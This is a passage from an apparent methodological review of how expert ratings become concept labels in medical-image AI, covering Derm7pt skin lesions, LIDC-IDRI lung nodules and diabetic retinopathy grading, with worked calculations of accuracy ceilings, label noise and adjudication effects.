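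The experts' disagreements were often about which adjective described a feature. When the researchers merged the four kinds of pigment network into one category, agreement rose to 100%. Everyone saw a network, but some called it atypical and others chose another kind. Five of the seven checklist criteria depend on the word "atypical" or "irregular".

The experts also marked where they saw each structure. All five marked only 11% of the small patches that any of them marked as blue-whitish veil, and only 3% of those marked as atypical network. Experts can therefore give the same rating while relying on different parts of the image, although exact overlap is hard to achieve for structures with blurred edges.

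Liopyris and colleagues conclude that one person's annotation may not be enough for a reference standard. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* supports this. Its benchmark was a dermatologist with more than 20 years of experience, and no colleague reached more than moderate agreement with that dermatologist on atypical networks.

### Deriving the 92.1% ceiling

Nápoles and colleagues asked how accurate a diagnosis could be if it depended only on the Derm7pt ratings. They call a lesion's set of seven values its concept profile. The available values allow 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 8,640 profiles, and 305 of them occur. Of these, 255 contain only melanoma images or only non-melanoma images, and the other 50 contain both.

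A classifier that sees only the profile must give the same answer for every image that has it. If a profile has m melanomas and b other lesions, the classifier can be right on at most the larger of those two numbers. Adding these up over all profiles and dividing by the number of images, N, gives the highest possible accuracy:

ceiling = Σ max(m, b) / N

The 255 consistent profiles cover 705 images, and a classifier can get all of them right. The 50 conflicting profiles cover 306 images. Choosing the more common diagnosis for each profile gets 226 right and 80 wrong. The highest possible accuracy is therefore (705 + 226) / 1,011, or 92.1%. Always answering "not melanoma" would score 75.1%.

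The most accurate rule may miss melanomas, because it labels a profile "not melanoma" when melanomas are the minority in it. To detect all 252 melanomas, a classifier would have to label all 50 conflicting profiles "melanoma". It would then mislabel 170 (22%) of the lesions that are not melanomas, and its accuracy would be 83.2%.

Even a score high enough for melanoma does not settle the diagnosis. A blue-whitish veil with irregular dots or globules scores 3 points, which is enough, but only 73% of the 159 images with both features were melanomas.

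Of the 252 melanomas, 136 (54%) have conflicting profiles. Nápoles and colleagues infer that the criteria work less well for melanomas than for other lesions. But some of this difference would arise because melanomas are the minority. If the profiles contained no information and each covered two randomly chosen images, 75% of melanomas would share a profile with another kind of lesion, while 25% of the other lesions would share one with a melanoma.

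### Rating errors or missing criteria?

Two lesions can have the same profile because someone rated one of them wrongly, or because they differ in a way that the checklist does not record. More accurate ratings would separate them only in the first case.

Nápoles and colleagues closely examine two lesions, a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless waxy growth), whose only recorded feature is hairpin-shaped vessels. When the researchers inspected the images, they thought the melanoma had irregular pigmentation and irregular vessels, which would give it a different profile. They stress that a dermatologist would need to confirm this.

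The pair also shows a mismatch between the checklist and the dataset. A seborrhoeic keratosis is not melanocytic. Argenziano and colleagues had observers first decide whether a lesion was melanocytic, and only then use the checklist to look for melanoma. Derm7pt's seven values do not include that first decision, so a model limited to them may fail on lesions the checklist was not meant to classify.

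We can't tell from how evenly a profile's diagnoses are split whether the conflict comes from rating noise or real uncertainty. Nápoles and colleagues treat a small minority diagnosis as a sign of noise and a more even split as a sign of real uncertainty. But in a profile with two images, one wrong rating is enough to produce an even split, and four of the five most ambiguous profiles they list have only two images.

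A different rater would probably have produced different conflicts. If two dermatologists agree on each criterion 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all seven criteria for only 21% of lesions (0.8⁷). Having several people rate the conflicting images again would show how many conflicts remain. Nápoles and colleagues consider re-rating the most solid remedy but reject it because it is too costly and experts might introduce new disagreements.

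### The ceiling for new patients and for real models

Rating errors can also raise the ceiling, because they can give lesions that really look alike different profiles, and a profile that occurs only once can't have conflicting diagnoses. If someone filled in all the Derm7pt values at random, with every value equally likely, about nine in ten images would have a unique profile. The ceiling would then be about 98%, higher than with the real ratings, even though the random values would be useless for diagnosis.

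For the same reason, 92.1% is probably too high for new patients. Suppose 30% of all lesions with a certain profile are melanomas. The best rule is then right 70% of the time. In a dataset with one such lesion, the calculation gives 100%, and with two it gives 79% on average. Derm7pt has only 3.3 images per profile on average, so this bias could be large.

The checklist's own rule, which doctors set in advance, performed worse. Carrera and colleagues counted a criterion as present if at least half the participants had marked it, then added up the points. The rule correctly identified 70.6% of melanomas and 57.5% of moles, which is about 61% accuracy on a set with the same share of melanomas as Derm7pt. The lesions in their study were unusually difficult and many raters were not specialists, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule.

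Nápoles and colleagues also claim that no hard concept bottleneck model can exceed 92.1% on the full dataset. A hard model rounds each concept score to a definite value before making the diagnosis. They treat a result above 92.1% as proof of concept leakage.

Their proof covers only classifiers that receive the human ratings, so this does not follow from it. A real model produces its own concept values from the image. In the hairpin-vessel pair, if a detector correctly identified irregular vessels in the melanoma, the two lesions would have different profiles, and the model could diagnose both correctly without leakage. A high score could also come from an easy test set, since Nápoles and colleagues note that the ceiling differs between the training and test data.

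So 92.1% is a limit for someone who diagnoses these 1,011 images from the recorded values alone. It applies to a hard model only as far as the model reproduces those values, including the wrong ones.

### What filtering removes

Nápoles and colleagues propose two ways to remove the conflicts. The symmetric filter deletes every image with a conflicting profile. The asymmetric filter deletes only the non-melanoma images with such a profile, on the view that missing a melanoma is worse than a false alarm.

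| | Full dataset | Symmetric filter | Asymmetric filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,011 | 705 | 841 |
| Melanomas | 252 | 116 | 252 |
| Other lesions per melanoma | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

The reported ceiling of 83.2% for the asymmetric version seems to be a mistake. The filter removes the other lesions from each conflicting profile and leaves only melanomas, so the ceiling is 100%. The 83.2% figure is the share of images that remain.

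Both filters use the diagnosis to decide which images to keep. A clinic can't do this, because it doesn't know the diagnosis in advance. The symmetric filter removes more than half of the melanomas, including the ones whose checklist profiles most resemble those of other lesions. The asymmetric filter keeps them but makes ambiguous profiles look like definite signs of melanoma, so a model trained on the result would probably raise too many false alarms.

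The researchers argue against training a concept bottleneck on contradictory examples, and say that a model trained on consistent data can still handle ambiguous cases. They did not test this, because they also removed contradictory examples from the test images. But contradictory examples are informative. If half the lesions with a certain profile are melanomas, a useful model should output a probability near 50%, and it can learn this only from data that include both the melanomas and the other lesions.

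### How well models match the ratings

Nápoles and colleagues trained hard bottleneck models with 19 image networks on the symmetrically filtered data. The best had a concept accuracy of 0.70. Always choosing each criterion's most common value would match 63% of the ratings in the full dataset, so 0.70 is a small improvement. But the training method gave extra weight to rare values, which can lower accuracy while making the model better at finding unusual structures.

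An accuracy of 0.70 corresponds roughly to a kappa of 0.39, assuming the model used each value as often as it occurs in the full dataset and would therefore match 51% of the ratings by chance. The human observers in the 2003 study averaged a kappa of 0.36 for the same seven structures when they could choose between categories such as absent, regular and irregular. The model's true kappa was probably a little lower than 0.39, because the filtered images vary less, which raises chance agreement.

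The best model thus seems to have matched the ratings about as well as one dermatologist matches another, though the reliability ceiling is higher, at roughly 0.6. Nápoles and colleagues think noise in the ratings, rather than the choice of network, mainly limited their models. But all 19 networks learned from the same few hundred images, which could have limited them just as much.

*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports stronger results for a newer model, but with different measures. The model's AUROC for concepts on Derm7pt is 0.910. Its F1 score, which balances missed concepts against false alarms, is 0.778 on Derm7pt and 0.820 on SkinCon, another set of skin images with concept labels. Neither measure can be converted to kappa without more information. As with the bird photographs, a match with the labels does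 not establish which evidence a detector used, although the paper presents the results as confirmation that genuine evidence drives the diagnosis.

Nápoles and colleagues' best model diagnosed 90% of the filtered test images correctly, and they conclude that accurate diagnosis does not require perfect concepts. This holds for diagnostic accuracy, though always answering "not melanoma" would be right on about 84% of the filtered dataset. It is less reassuring for a doctor who wants to check the model's reasons. If a model gets each of seven criteria right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, all seven match the recorded ratings for only 8% of lesions. The errors are probably not independent, so the true share may be higher, but many correct diagnoses must still have come with at least one criterion that contradicted the recorded rating.

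## Lung nodules: four radiologists and a five-point scale

LIDC-IDRI is a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from seven American academic centres. It includes up to four ratings for each lung nodule, a small rounded spot that may or may not be cancer, whereas Derm7pt records only one value per criterion for each skin lesion. Researchers have trained many concept models on LIDC-IDRI, but they turn the ratings into labels in such different ways that the models' scores are hard to compare.

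### Two reads and no forced consensus

*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes how twelve radiologists at five centres read the scans. Four of them, each from a different centre, read each scan twice. In the first read, which was blinded, each worked alone and sorted lesions into nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules, and other abnormalities of at least 3 mm. In the second, each could see the other three radiologists' anonymous marks and could keep, change or delete their own marks or add new ones, without having to reach a consensus.

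After this second read, each radiologist independently rated the features of every lesion they still considered a nodule of at least 3 mm. In total, 2,669 lesions received this label from at least one radiologist, including 928 (35%) from all four and 777 (29%) from only one. Some of the disagreement was about size, because all four called 1,547 of the lesions nodules of some size. The team had also deliberately left the word "nodule" undefined.

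A lesion with only one such mark has only one rating of each feature. The other three radiologists had usually seen the mark and decided the lesion didn't belong in the category, so the ratings are not missing at random. If a study keeps every lesion, some of its labels come from one radiologist's view of a lesion that the other three would have left out. Requiring three or four marks gives steadier labels but probably also selects clearer nodules, and either effect could raise a model's score.

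The files don't identify the radiologists, and the order in which they are listed may change from one file to the next. Researchers therefore can't estimate each rater's habits across scans, as the Dawid–Skene method requires. Liu, Zhao and Pang (2023), in *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks*, based their labels mainly on the average of the first two radiologists listed. They chose those two because their ratings looked similar and stable, which assumes that each position refers to the same radiologist in every file.

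### What the radiologists rated

The radiologists rated eight features and the likelihood of cancer. The last column of the table has the four radiologists' ratings of a nodule that Liu and colleagues picked at random.

| Feature | Scale | Ratings of one nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 1 extremely subtle, 5 obvious | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Internal structure | Soft tissue, fluid, fat or air | Soft tissue (all four) |
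| Calcification | Five patterns, or absent | Absent (all four) |
| Sphericity | 1 linear, 3 ovoid, 5 round | 3, 4, 3, 5 |
| Margin | 1 poorly defined, 5 sharp | 3, 4, 2, 4 |
| Lobulation (bulges in the outline) | 1 none, 5 marked | 3, 5, 3, 1 |
| Spiculation (spikes at the edge) | 1 none, 5 marked | 4, 5, 3, 5 |
| Texture | 1 non-solid, 3 part-solid, 5 solid | 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| Malignancy | 1 highly unlikely, 5 highly suspicious | 5, 5, 5, 4 |

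In the same nodule, one radiologist saw no lobulation and another saw marked lobulation, yet all four suspected cancer. The scales for margin, lobulation and spiculation define only 1 and 5, so radiologists had to decide for themselves what a 2, 3 or 4 meant. The name "subtlety" can mislead, because a high score means the nodule is easy to see.

Armato and colleagues did not measure how consistently the radiologists rated these features. *Measuring Interobserver Disagreement in Rating Diagnostic Characteristics of Pulmonary Nodule* (2017) reports that radiologists disagreed more about some features than others, and that combining ratings improved agreement. In *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2018) report that radiologists agreed much less on the full scales than on the same ratings reduced to two values.

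Agreement between readers varies widely in other collections of nodules. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, a study of small solid nodules, kappa was 0.77 for lobulation and at least 0.80 for margin, spiculation and calcification. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, pairs of readers agreed on the margin 64% of the time. The nodules, readers and measures of agreement all differed, so neither result can be applied to LIDC-IDRI.

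### Spiculation and lobulation on inconsistent scales

In about 100 of the first 399 cases released, the five centres used inconsistent rating systems for spiculation and lobulation. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the data, discloses this on the collection's web page but does not identify the cases there or explain how the systems differed. In March 2010 it added that earlier documentation had reversed both scales, which should run from 1 for none to 5 for marked.

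The wrong documentation suggests that some radiologists may have used 1 for marked spiculation while others used 1 for none, although the error itself doesn't change existing ratings.

Nobody seems to have corrected the ratings. In its March 2010 note, the archive wrote that the inconsistency "still remains to be corrected", and those words were still on the page after maintenance in February 2020. The archive fixed other errors in the meantime, including one patient's file in 2012 and several files in 2018. The consortium's quality check had flagged possible errors in 449 of the 1,018 scans, but it covered the marks and outlines, not the consistency of the feature ratings.

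On a reversed five-point scale, a rating of r becomes 6 − r. Suppose all four radiologists see marked spiculation. If one of them uses the scale backwards, the ratings are 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the mean falls from 5 to 4. If two do, the mean is 3. A nodule with no spiculation would then also have a mean of 3, so the label no longer gives any information about the nodule. The median stays at 5 with one reversed rating, but it also falls to 3 with two.

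The damage to the whole dataset could be small or large, depending on how many of the four ratings were reversed for each affected nodule. Liu and colleagues tabulated the spiculation grades of 3,091 nodule images, of which 1,677 had a grade of 1 and 260 had a grade of 5. About 100 of the 1,018 scans are affected, so suppose that 10% of these grades were reversed. About 168 images of nodules without spiculation would then be graded 5, alongside 234 images correctly graded 5, so 42% of the 5s would be wrong. A perfect detector would correlate with the labels at only 0.73. If instead only one of the four ratings was reversed in those images, and the radiologists otherwise agreed, the detector would correlate with the mean rating at 0.98.

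Shen and colleagues left out spiculation and lobulation because of the known errors. This was safe, but they acknowledge that these two features are more closely associated with malignancy than the ones they kept. Their table of the rating scales still has the old order, with 1 for marked, eight years after the correction. A less drastic remedy would be to drop only the 399 early cases and keep the other 611 patients, which is feasible because the archive provides a table linking the old case numbers to the new ones.

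Other researchers keep all the nodules. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) describes spiculation and lobulation detectors trained on all 2,610 nodules in its version of the dataset, presumably including the affected ones. Only about 1,900 lesions had ratings from two or more radiologists, so at least 700 or so of those nodules must also have had only one radiologist's rating.

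### One nodule, several labels

Suppose four radiologists rate a nodule's spiculation as 2, 2, 4 and 5, all using the scale correctly. A researcher who needs a yes-or-no label has to choose how to combine the ratings and where to set the cut-off.

| Rule | Result | Spiculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, present from 3 | 3.25 | Present |
| Mean, present from 4 | 3.25 | Absent |
| Median, present from 3 | 3 | Present |
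| Most frequent rating, present from 3 | 2 | Absent |
| Vote, each rating counting as present from 3 | 2 votes to 2 | Tied |

Researchers have used most of these rules on LIDC-IDRI, though not always for spiculation. Shen and colleagues averaged the ratings for each feature with ordered grades and used 4 as the cutoff. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* uses the median. *Use of fractals in determining the malignancy degree of lung nodules* takes the most frequent malignancy rating. With four raters, changing one rating can leave that rule without an answer. If one of the two 2s in the example were a 3, every rating would occur once.

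*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) describes a model trained without the cut-off, using mean ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 3.25 becomes 0.56. This preserves more of the scale but loses the disagreement, since ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 4, from radiologists who nearly agree, also give 0.56. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) treats each radiologist's record of a nodule as a separate data point. This keeps the disagreement, but if a cut-off then turns the example nodule's ratings into two "present" and two "absent" labels, a detector that gives one answer per nodule can match only half of them.

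The mean or median of calcification ratings makes little sense because the numbers stand for categories. Popcorn calcification is coded as 1 and absent calcification as 6. If two radiologists choose popcorn and two choose absent, both the mean and the median are 3.5, which falls between the codes for "solid" and "non-central". Shen and colleagues took a majority vote instead.

### What a model can score without looking

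In Liu and colleagues' sample, the internal structure was soft tissue in 3,075 of the 3,091 images. A model that always answered "soft tissue" would be right 99.5% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Only the other 16 images could test whether a model recognised anything else. Shen and colleagues excluded the feature because nearly every nodule had the same value.

Less extreme skew also matters, and how much depends on the scoring rule. Some researchers count a predicted grade as correct if it is within one point of the radiologists' grade. This is reasonable because another radiologist might easily have given the neighbouring grade. But on a five-point scale, the rule counts a prediction of 2 as correct for grades 1, 2 and 3, and a prediction of 4 as correct for grades 3, 4 and 5.

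The next table gives the accuracy of the best constant answer for each rule, calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts. "Cut at 3" means grades 3 to 5 form one label and grades 1 and 2 the other.

| Feature | Exact grade | Cut at 3 | Cut at 4 | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 49% | 90% | 71% | 90% |
| Sphericity | 32% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Margin | 43% | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| Lobulation | 45% | 71% | 85% | 85% |
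| Spiculation | 54% | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| Texture | 81% | 94% | 90% | 94% |
| Malignancy | 29% | 66% | 63% | 73% |

A program can therefore score 32% or 93% on sphericity without examining an image, depending on the scoring rule. Weighted kappa is a better way to give credit for near misses, because a constant answer scores 0. Allowing a one-point error is especially inappropriate for calcification, where "central" is coded as 5 and "absent" as 6. A model could report calcium in the centre of a nodule that has none and still be within one point.

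Shen and colleagues' results look different next to the accuracy of a constant answer, which can be calculated from their label counts.

| Feature | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of a constant answer | AUROC of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 90.8% | 88.3% | 0.930 |
| Texture | 83.4% | 87.8% | 0.850 |
| Margin | 72.5% | 61.4% | 0.776 |
| Subtlety | 71.9% | 63.1% | 0.803 |
| Sphericity | 55.2% | 54.2% | 0.568 |

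For texture, the network was less accurate than giving every nodule the same answer would have been, but it ranked nodules by solidity fairly well, as measured by AUROC. Training gave extra weight to the rarer label, which tends to lower accuracy. The network learned very little about sphericity by either measure.

At least one of the network's sphericity errors may have been an error in the radiologists' rating. Shen and colleagues describe a nodule that the radiologists rated as round but the network did not. It looks round in the horizontal slices but elongated in the other two planes. The network received a three-dimensional block, while the LIDC radiologists had only horizontal slices. They could scroll through the slices, but judging height that way is harder.

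Constant answers may also explain a strange result from Liu and colleagues, who compared two versions of a network in five rounds of cross-validation, with spiculation reduced to "none" or "marked".

| Round | First version | Second version | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 86.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 71.7% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 100% |

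If one network always output "none" and the other always output "marked", their accuracies would add up to exactly 100%. They do in four of the five rounds, both for this feature and for lobulation. Liu and colleagues attribute the second version's higher accuracy to the extra image measurements it received, but that version may simply have output the more common rating every time.

### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

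The studies differ in their choice of nodules as well as in their labels and scoring. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022) starts from nodules that at least one radiologist annotated, whereas Shen and colleagues required three.

| Work | Nodules or ratings used | How ratings became labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 4,252 annotations of nodules identified by at least three radiologists | Mean, cut at 4 |
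| *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* | Nodules annotated by at least one radiologist | Median, for malignancy |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,724 nodules chosen at random | Mainly the mean of the first two radiologists listed, cut at 3 |
| *Certified, Not Explained* | Nodules from patients 1 to 600 | Mean, rescaled to 0–1 |
| *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* | 3,918 single-reader records from 742 patients | Each reader's malignancy rating, with 3 excluded |
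| *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* | 2,610 nodules | Median |

Liu and colleagues' best network averaged 89% accuracy over six features, and Shen and colleagues' older network averaged about 75% over five. The newer network may be better, but these averages can't establish that, because Liu and colleagues included spiculation, on which their network scored 98%, and split most rating scales at 3, where the labels for sphericity and margin are more lopsided. On margin, their network scored only 66%, below Shen and colleagues' 73%.

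Shen and colleagues counted each radiologist's annotation as a separate example but gave all annotations of a nodule the same label. Their 4,252 examples therefore cover only about 1,060 to 1,420 different nodules, which makes their results less certain than if every example were a different nodule. They did keep each scan's annotations together when they divided the data, so no nodule could appear in both the training and test sets.

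*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) examines how many concept ratings a model needs by training it with ratings for 0% to 100% of patients. The 0% setting may still use ratings, because the researchers calculated summary values for the concepts from the training patients. They also averaged the predictions of five models, which often improves a score, so a comparison with a single model from another study would not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the method.

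Scores are easier to compare within one study than across studies. In *Certified, Not Explained*, all the competing models used the same image crops, test splits and concept labels. To compare models across studies, researchers would have to rerun them on a shared list of nodules. In 2011, Armato and colleagues asked researchers to identify the cases in every study and, when they selected nodules by the radiologists' ratings, to explain how they reconciled differences between the radiologists.

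### Suspicion instead of diagnosis

Most of these models are meant to predict cancer, but they are usually trained to predict the radiologists' malignancy rating. The radiologists had no clinical information about the patients, and as a general guide they rated each nodule as if it belonged to a 60-year-old male smoker. The rating is therefore a judgment of how suspicious the nodule would look in that patient, even if the real patient was a young non-smoker.

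LIDC-IDRI includes diagnostic information for only 268 of the scans. Armato and colleagues say this information is mostly about the patient rather than a particular nodule, so it may not show which of several nodules was cancerous. Some diagnoses came from biopsy or surgery, but others were based on seeing no change over two years. The archive has no more diagnoses to add because the project has ended.

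A model can predict radiologists' suspicion well without predicting cancer well. Suppose the radiologists' yes-or-no suspicion is correct for 80 of 100 nodules, and a model agrees with them on 90. The model is correct for only 70 nodules if all 10 disagreements are on nodules the radiologists judged correctly, and for 90 if all 10 are on nodules they misjudged. If it disagrees equally often on both kinds of nodule, it is correct for 74.

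How a study treats uncertain nodules also changes the task. Shen and colleagues count a nodule with a mean malignancy rating of 3 as benign. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* leaves out records with a rating of 3, which removes many of the cases where a doctor would most want help. The researchers acknowledge that leaving them out does not make the model more reliable in a clinic. Nodules labeled 3 can be common, making up 46 of the 100 in *Use of fractals in determining the malignancy degree of lung nodules*.

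The malignancy rating creates the same circularity as the Kellgren–Lawrence grade for knees, because the same radiologists rated both the features and the malignancy from the same scan. If they believe that spikes indicate cancer, they will tend to give spiculated nodules a high malignancy rating, and a concept model can learn that belief whether or not it is correct. Liu and colleagues found that, of all eight features, spiculation correlated most strongly with rated malignancy. That correlation is good evidence about how radiologists judge nodules, but only indirect evidence about cancer.

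Dumaev, Molodyakov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Explainable Malignancy Scoring on Pulmonary Nodules in CT Images*, built a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a user can see how much spiculation or texture raised the score. They report that the relationships it learned are consistent with clinical practice. Because radiologists supplied the targets, a successful model should reproduce clinical practice, including any mistakes in it.

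*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* avoids the circularity. Its concept detectors learned from LIDC-IDRI ratings, but its malignancy labels came from two lung cancer screening collections, in which 555 of 6,163 and 264 of 2,487 nodules were malignant. The concepts could therefore fail to predict cancer, as in the breast ultrasound study. But the feature ratings came only from LIDC-IDRI, so the screening labels can't be used to check whether a high spiculation score on a screening scan matches what a radiologist would see there.

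## Diabetic eye disease: what changes when images are rated again

The LIDC radiologists rated each nodule's features only once, after a second read in which they could see one another's marks, so nobody can tell how stable their judgments were. Studies of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, have measured that stability, as well as how labels change when specialists discuss an image and how the new labels affect a model's score.

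### From red dots to a grade

Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, describe the signs doctors look for in photographs of the retina. The first sign is usually a microaneurysm, a small red dot where the wall of a capillary bulges. A haemorrhage is a bleed inside the retina, and a small one can look much like a microaneurysm. Hard exudates are yellow deposits of fat leaked from damaged vessels. Graders combine these signs and some rarer ones into a single grade, usually on a five-step international scale.

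| Grade | Main features |
|---|---|
| None | No signs of retinopathy |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, but less than severe |
| Severe | Many haemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, veins of uneven width in at least two, or abnormal capillaries in at least one |
| Proliferative | New vessels growing on the retina, or bleeding in front of it |

Screening programmes commonly refer patients to a specialist if their disease is graded moderate or worse. If the only sign of disease in an eye is one red dot, the choice between "microaneurysm" and "haemorrhage" can therefore decide whether the patient is referred.

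Graders separately judge swelling of the macula, the area around the centre of sharp vision. One colour photograph cannot show the swelling, so they look for hard exudates near the centre. Rating the same photograph again can settle whether exudates are present, but not whether the retina is swollen. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, a 2026 study, leaves out macular disease for this reason.

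Most of the models in these studies output only a grade, not a score for each feature, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about concept detectors. But the grade depends so closely on the features that researchers could trace many changed grades to a particular kind of dot or bleed.

### Grading the same photograph twice

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, had 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees grade 128,175 photographs for an early neural network. They picked about 10% of the photographs at random for the same person to grade again. The 16 graders with enough repeats agreed with their own earlier answers about referral 94.0% of the time. Different graders agreed with each other 95.5% of the time, measured for 26 graders.

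Doctors are unlikely to agree with colleagues more than with themselves. The two figures cover different sets of graders, and their confidence intervals overlap. Both also measure percent agreement, which can hide disagreement about the less common answer. In one test set, only 7.8% of the gradable photographs needed referral. All eight graders agreed on 85.6% of the photographs that the majority considered not referable, but on only 19.6% of the referable ones.

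For the test sets, Gulshan and colleagues invited the graders who had been most consistent with themselves. Choosing graders this way makes the labels more repeatable, but not necessarily more valid.

Repeat tests are often too small to give precise results. In *Detection and Measurement of Hypopyon*, a 2026 study of a different eye condition, two graders rated a random 23 of 79 eyes a second time. One grader changed a single answer, which gave a kappa of 0.89 with a confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.00.

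Agreement can be much lower among clinicians who have not trained as graders. In Poland, which has no training scheme for graders, three retina specialists all agreed on 385 of 670 eyes, according to *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, only two had undisputed grades. In 2025, *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* also found lower agreement on moderate disease, with 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists matching the recorded grade in only 37.5% of their answers, compared with 64.8% overall.

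### What three specialists changed by discussing images

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

The adjudicated grade differed from the majority vote of the same three people on 113 photographs, or 6%. Discussion raised the grade in 97 of these. The most common change was from "none" to "mild", in 58 cases, so the vote had missed the disease in nearly half of the 125 eyes finally graded mild. For moderate or worse disease, the vote had a sensitivity of 88.1%, compared with 74.4% to 82.1% for the individual specialists.

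Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists graded the same photographs. Their majority vote differed from the adjudicated grade for 193 of them, and a retina specialist assigned a likely cause to each difference.

| Likely cause | Photographs | Adjudicated grade higher | Adjudicated grade lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
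| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Missed microaneurysms nearly always led to a grade that was too low, and artefacts usually led to one that was too high. Many artefacts came from dust or a flaw in the lens and recurred across photographs, so they could lead several graders to make the same error, which adding more graders to the vote would not reliably correct.

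These causes are one specialist's opinion. The comparison also mixes the effect of discussion with that of extra training, since the ophthalmologists were less specialised than the panel. The 113 changes within the panel are better evidence about adjudication, but the specialists both re-examined the images and discussed them. No group re-examined the images without discussion, so a second look alone might have revealed some of the missed dots.

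### The same models under two reference standards

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their network for detecting moderate or worse disease, using the specialists' grades from before and after adjudication.

| Network | AUROC against the majority vote | AUROC against the adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

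When scored against the adjudicated grades, which are better labels than the vote, the two weaker networks did worse and the best one did the same. The total improvement from the original to the final network is therefore 0.044 by the adjudicated grades, compared with 0.034 by the vote.

The choice of labels mattered more for mild disease. Sharper images raised the AUROC by only about a percentage point when the majority vote was the reference, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grades were. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in a 299 × 299 image but nearly seven in a 779 × 779 image. If the network detects one that most graders overlook, its correct answer counts as an error against the vote. A developer relying on the vote could easily have concluded that the extra resolution wasn't worthwhile.

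Krause and colleagues used a small set of 3,737 other photographs to choose the network's settings, and they also argue that adjudicating the grades for these photographs substantially improved the network. The table can't confirm this, because the final network also had more training data and a newer design. Choosing settings using adjudicated grades may also have tuned the network to the way adjudication panels grade.

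Gulshan and colleagues had already found that a fixed model's measured performance can depend heavily on the reference grades. When they scored their network against one grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5 grades, its specificity (at 97% sensitivity) appeared to fall by 36%. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of the field, still warns that labelling methods can change AUROC substantially, and recommends that researchers document how they adjudicated.

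Individual ophthalmologists missed about a quarter of the eyes that had moderate or worse disease according to the adjudicated grades. The final network missed 3% of them, but wrongly flagged 8% of the other eyes, compared with 1% to 2.5% for the ophthalmologists. Its weighted kappa over all five grades was 0.84, about the same as theirs. Krause and colleagues had set the network to be highly sensitive, which suits screening and partly explains why it missed fewer cases.

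### Overlooked evidence, authority and convention

Specialists who discuss an image can recover evidence that a majority vote would discard. Suppose each specialist, working alone, notices a faint microaneurysm 40% of the time. If their chances are independent, a majority of three reports it 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27% of the time, so adding raters makes the label worse. But at least one of three specialists notices it 78% of the time, and that person can point it out to the others. Methods that estimate a true label from several independent ratings can give more weight to a better rater, but they don't give that rater a chance to show the others the microaneurysm.

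Errors can spread in the same way. If each specialist mistakes a speck of dust for a microaneurysm 10% of the time, a majority vote of three accepts it in 3% of cases, but at least one of them will argue for it in 27%. The result then depends on whether the others examine the image critically or defer.

Krause and colleagues' figures can't rule out that some specialists deferred to another during the discussion. One specialist's grades from before the discussion agreed with the eventual consensus with a weighted kappa of 0.91, as high as the panel's majority vote. The other two specialists had kappas of 0.82 and 0.80. The first specialist may have seen more in the images, or the others may have given way more often. We would need an external criterion or a second panel to distinguish these explanations.

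The panel also reached agreement by refining its definitions. The written scale was unclear in places, for example on whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and many disputes ended once the three specialists agreed on more precise rules. For macular swelling, some specialists had counted hard exudates within two disc diameters (widths of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye), while the protocol allowed only one. Changing from two to one can change the label even if the specialists see the same features in the photograph. Krause and colleagues used the two-diameter rule for the photographs on which they chose settings and the one-diameter rule for the final test.

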